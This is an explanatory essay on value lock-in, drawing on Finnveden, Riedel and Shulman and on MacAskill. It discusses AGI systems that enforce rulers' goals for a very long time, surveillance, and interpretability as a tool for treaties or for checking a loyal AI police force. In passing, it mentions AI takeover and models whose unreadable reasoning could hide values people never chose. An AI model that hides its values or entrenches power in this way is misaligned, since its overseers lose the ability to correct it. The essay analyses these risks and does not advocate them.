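Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) says that a feature of the world becomes locked in when how it will turn out in the long run becomes much less uncertain. This definition doesn't mention switching costs, and human extinction would count as lock-in. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller range than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

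Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it feasible for rulers to lock in their goals. Rulers could store a detailed record of those goals in many places, with error correction to keep it intact. They could put AGI systems in charge of enforcing the goals, and restart the original version from time to time to check whether later ones had drifted. With the support of most of the world's economic and military powers, such an institution might last for millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that this is likely, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably.

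Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill describes leaders who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". He expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured by its variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

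MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that concern him most, the rulers could change society but never want to. This is the main difference from technical lock-in. Hardly anyone would refuse an offer to move all of Japan to a single electrical frequency overnight at no cost, but a dictator would refuse a free election however little it cost to hold.

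Technical lock-in seems minor by comparison. In the earlier example, people with wealth of 1,000 lost 50 or 200 because of a bad design. If a dictator spent the whole 1,000 on monuments, everybody else would lose all of it. People with good aims and an awkward power grid can still do most of what they want, and they have a reason to improve the grid. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that groups with different values could design AI systems to enforce a compromise. If that works, similar systems could help the owners of incompatible networks keep an agreement to change together.

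However, some technical choices could help entrench values. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which led larger groups to live close together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. But Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a new technology could let a powerless group overtake a coalition that already dominated the world, so technical choices would have the most influence before anyone was dominant.

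Security equipment is a more direct danger. MacAskill expects that during very rapid AI progress, governments will want widespread surveillance, partly to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. Finnveden and colleagues point out that once a society has paid the fixed costs of becoming more stable, it may be cheap to make it more stable still. If a surveillance system costs 100 to build and 1 a year to run, a government that builds it for a ten-year emergency pays 110, but keeping it for another ten years costs only 10 more. The equipment therefore makes it much cheaper for rulers to stay in power, whatever their values.

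The ability to inspect AI systems could either prevent or promote value lock-in. If models' reasoning becomes unreadable, people will find it harder to notice that an AI has values they never chose. But MacAskill points out that if people could understand an AGI's internal workings in detail, two countries could verify a treaty that AGI would then enforce indefinitely. A dictator could use the same methods to check that an AI police force was loyal.

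How much later generations would lose from technical lock-in therefore depends on the technology. The argument that the loss is minor is convincing for power stations, voltages and probably most chip designs, which have no obvious effect on what anyone values. It is much weaker for systems that determine who can monitor, command or inspect AI, because a bad choice of system could also leave people unable to correct that choice.
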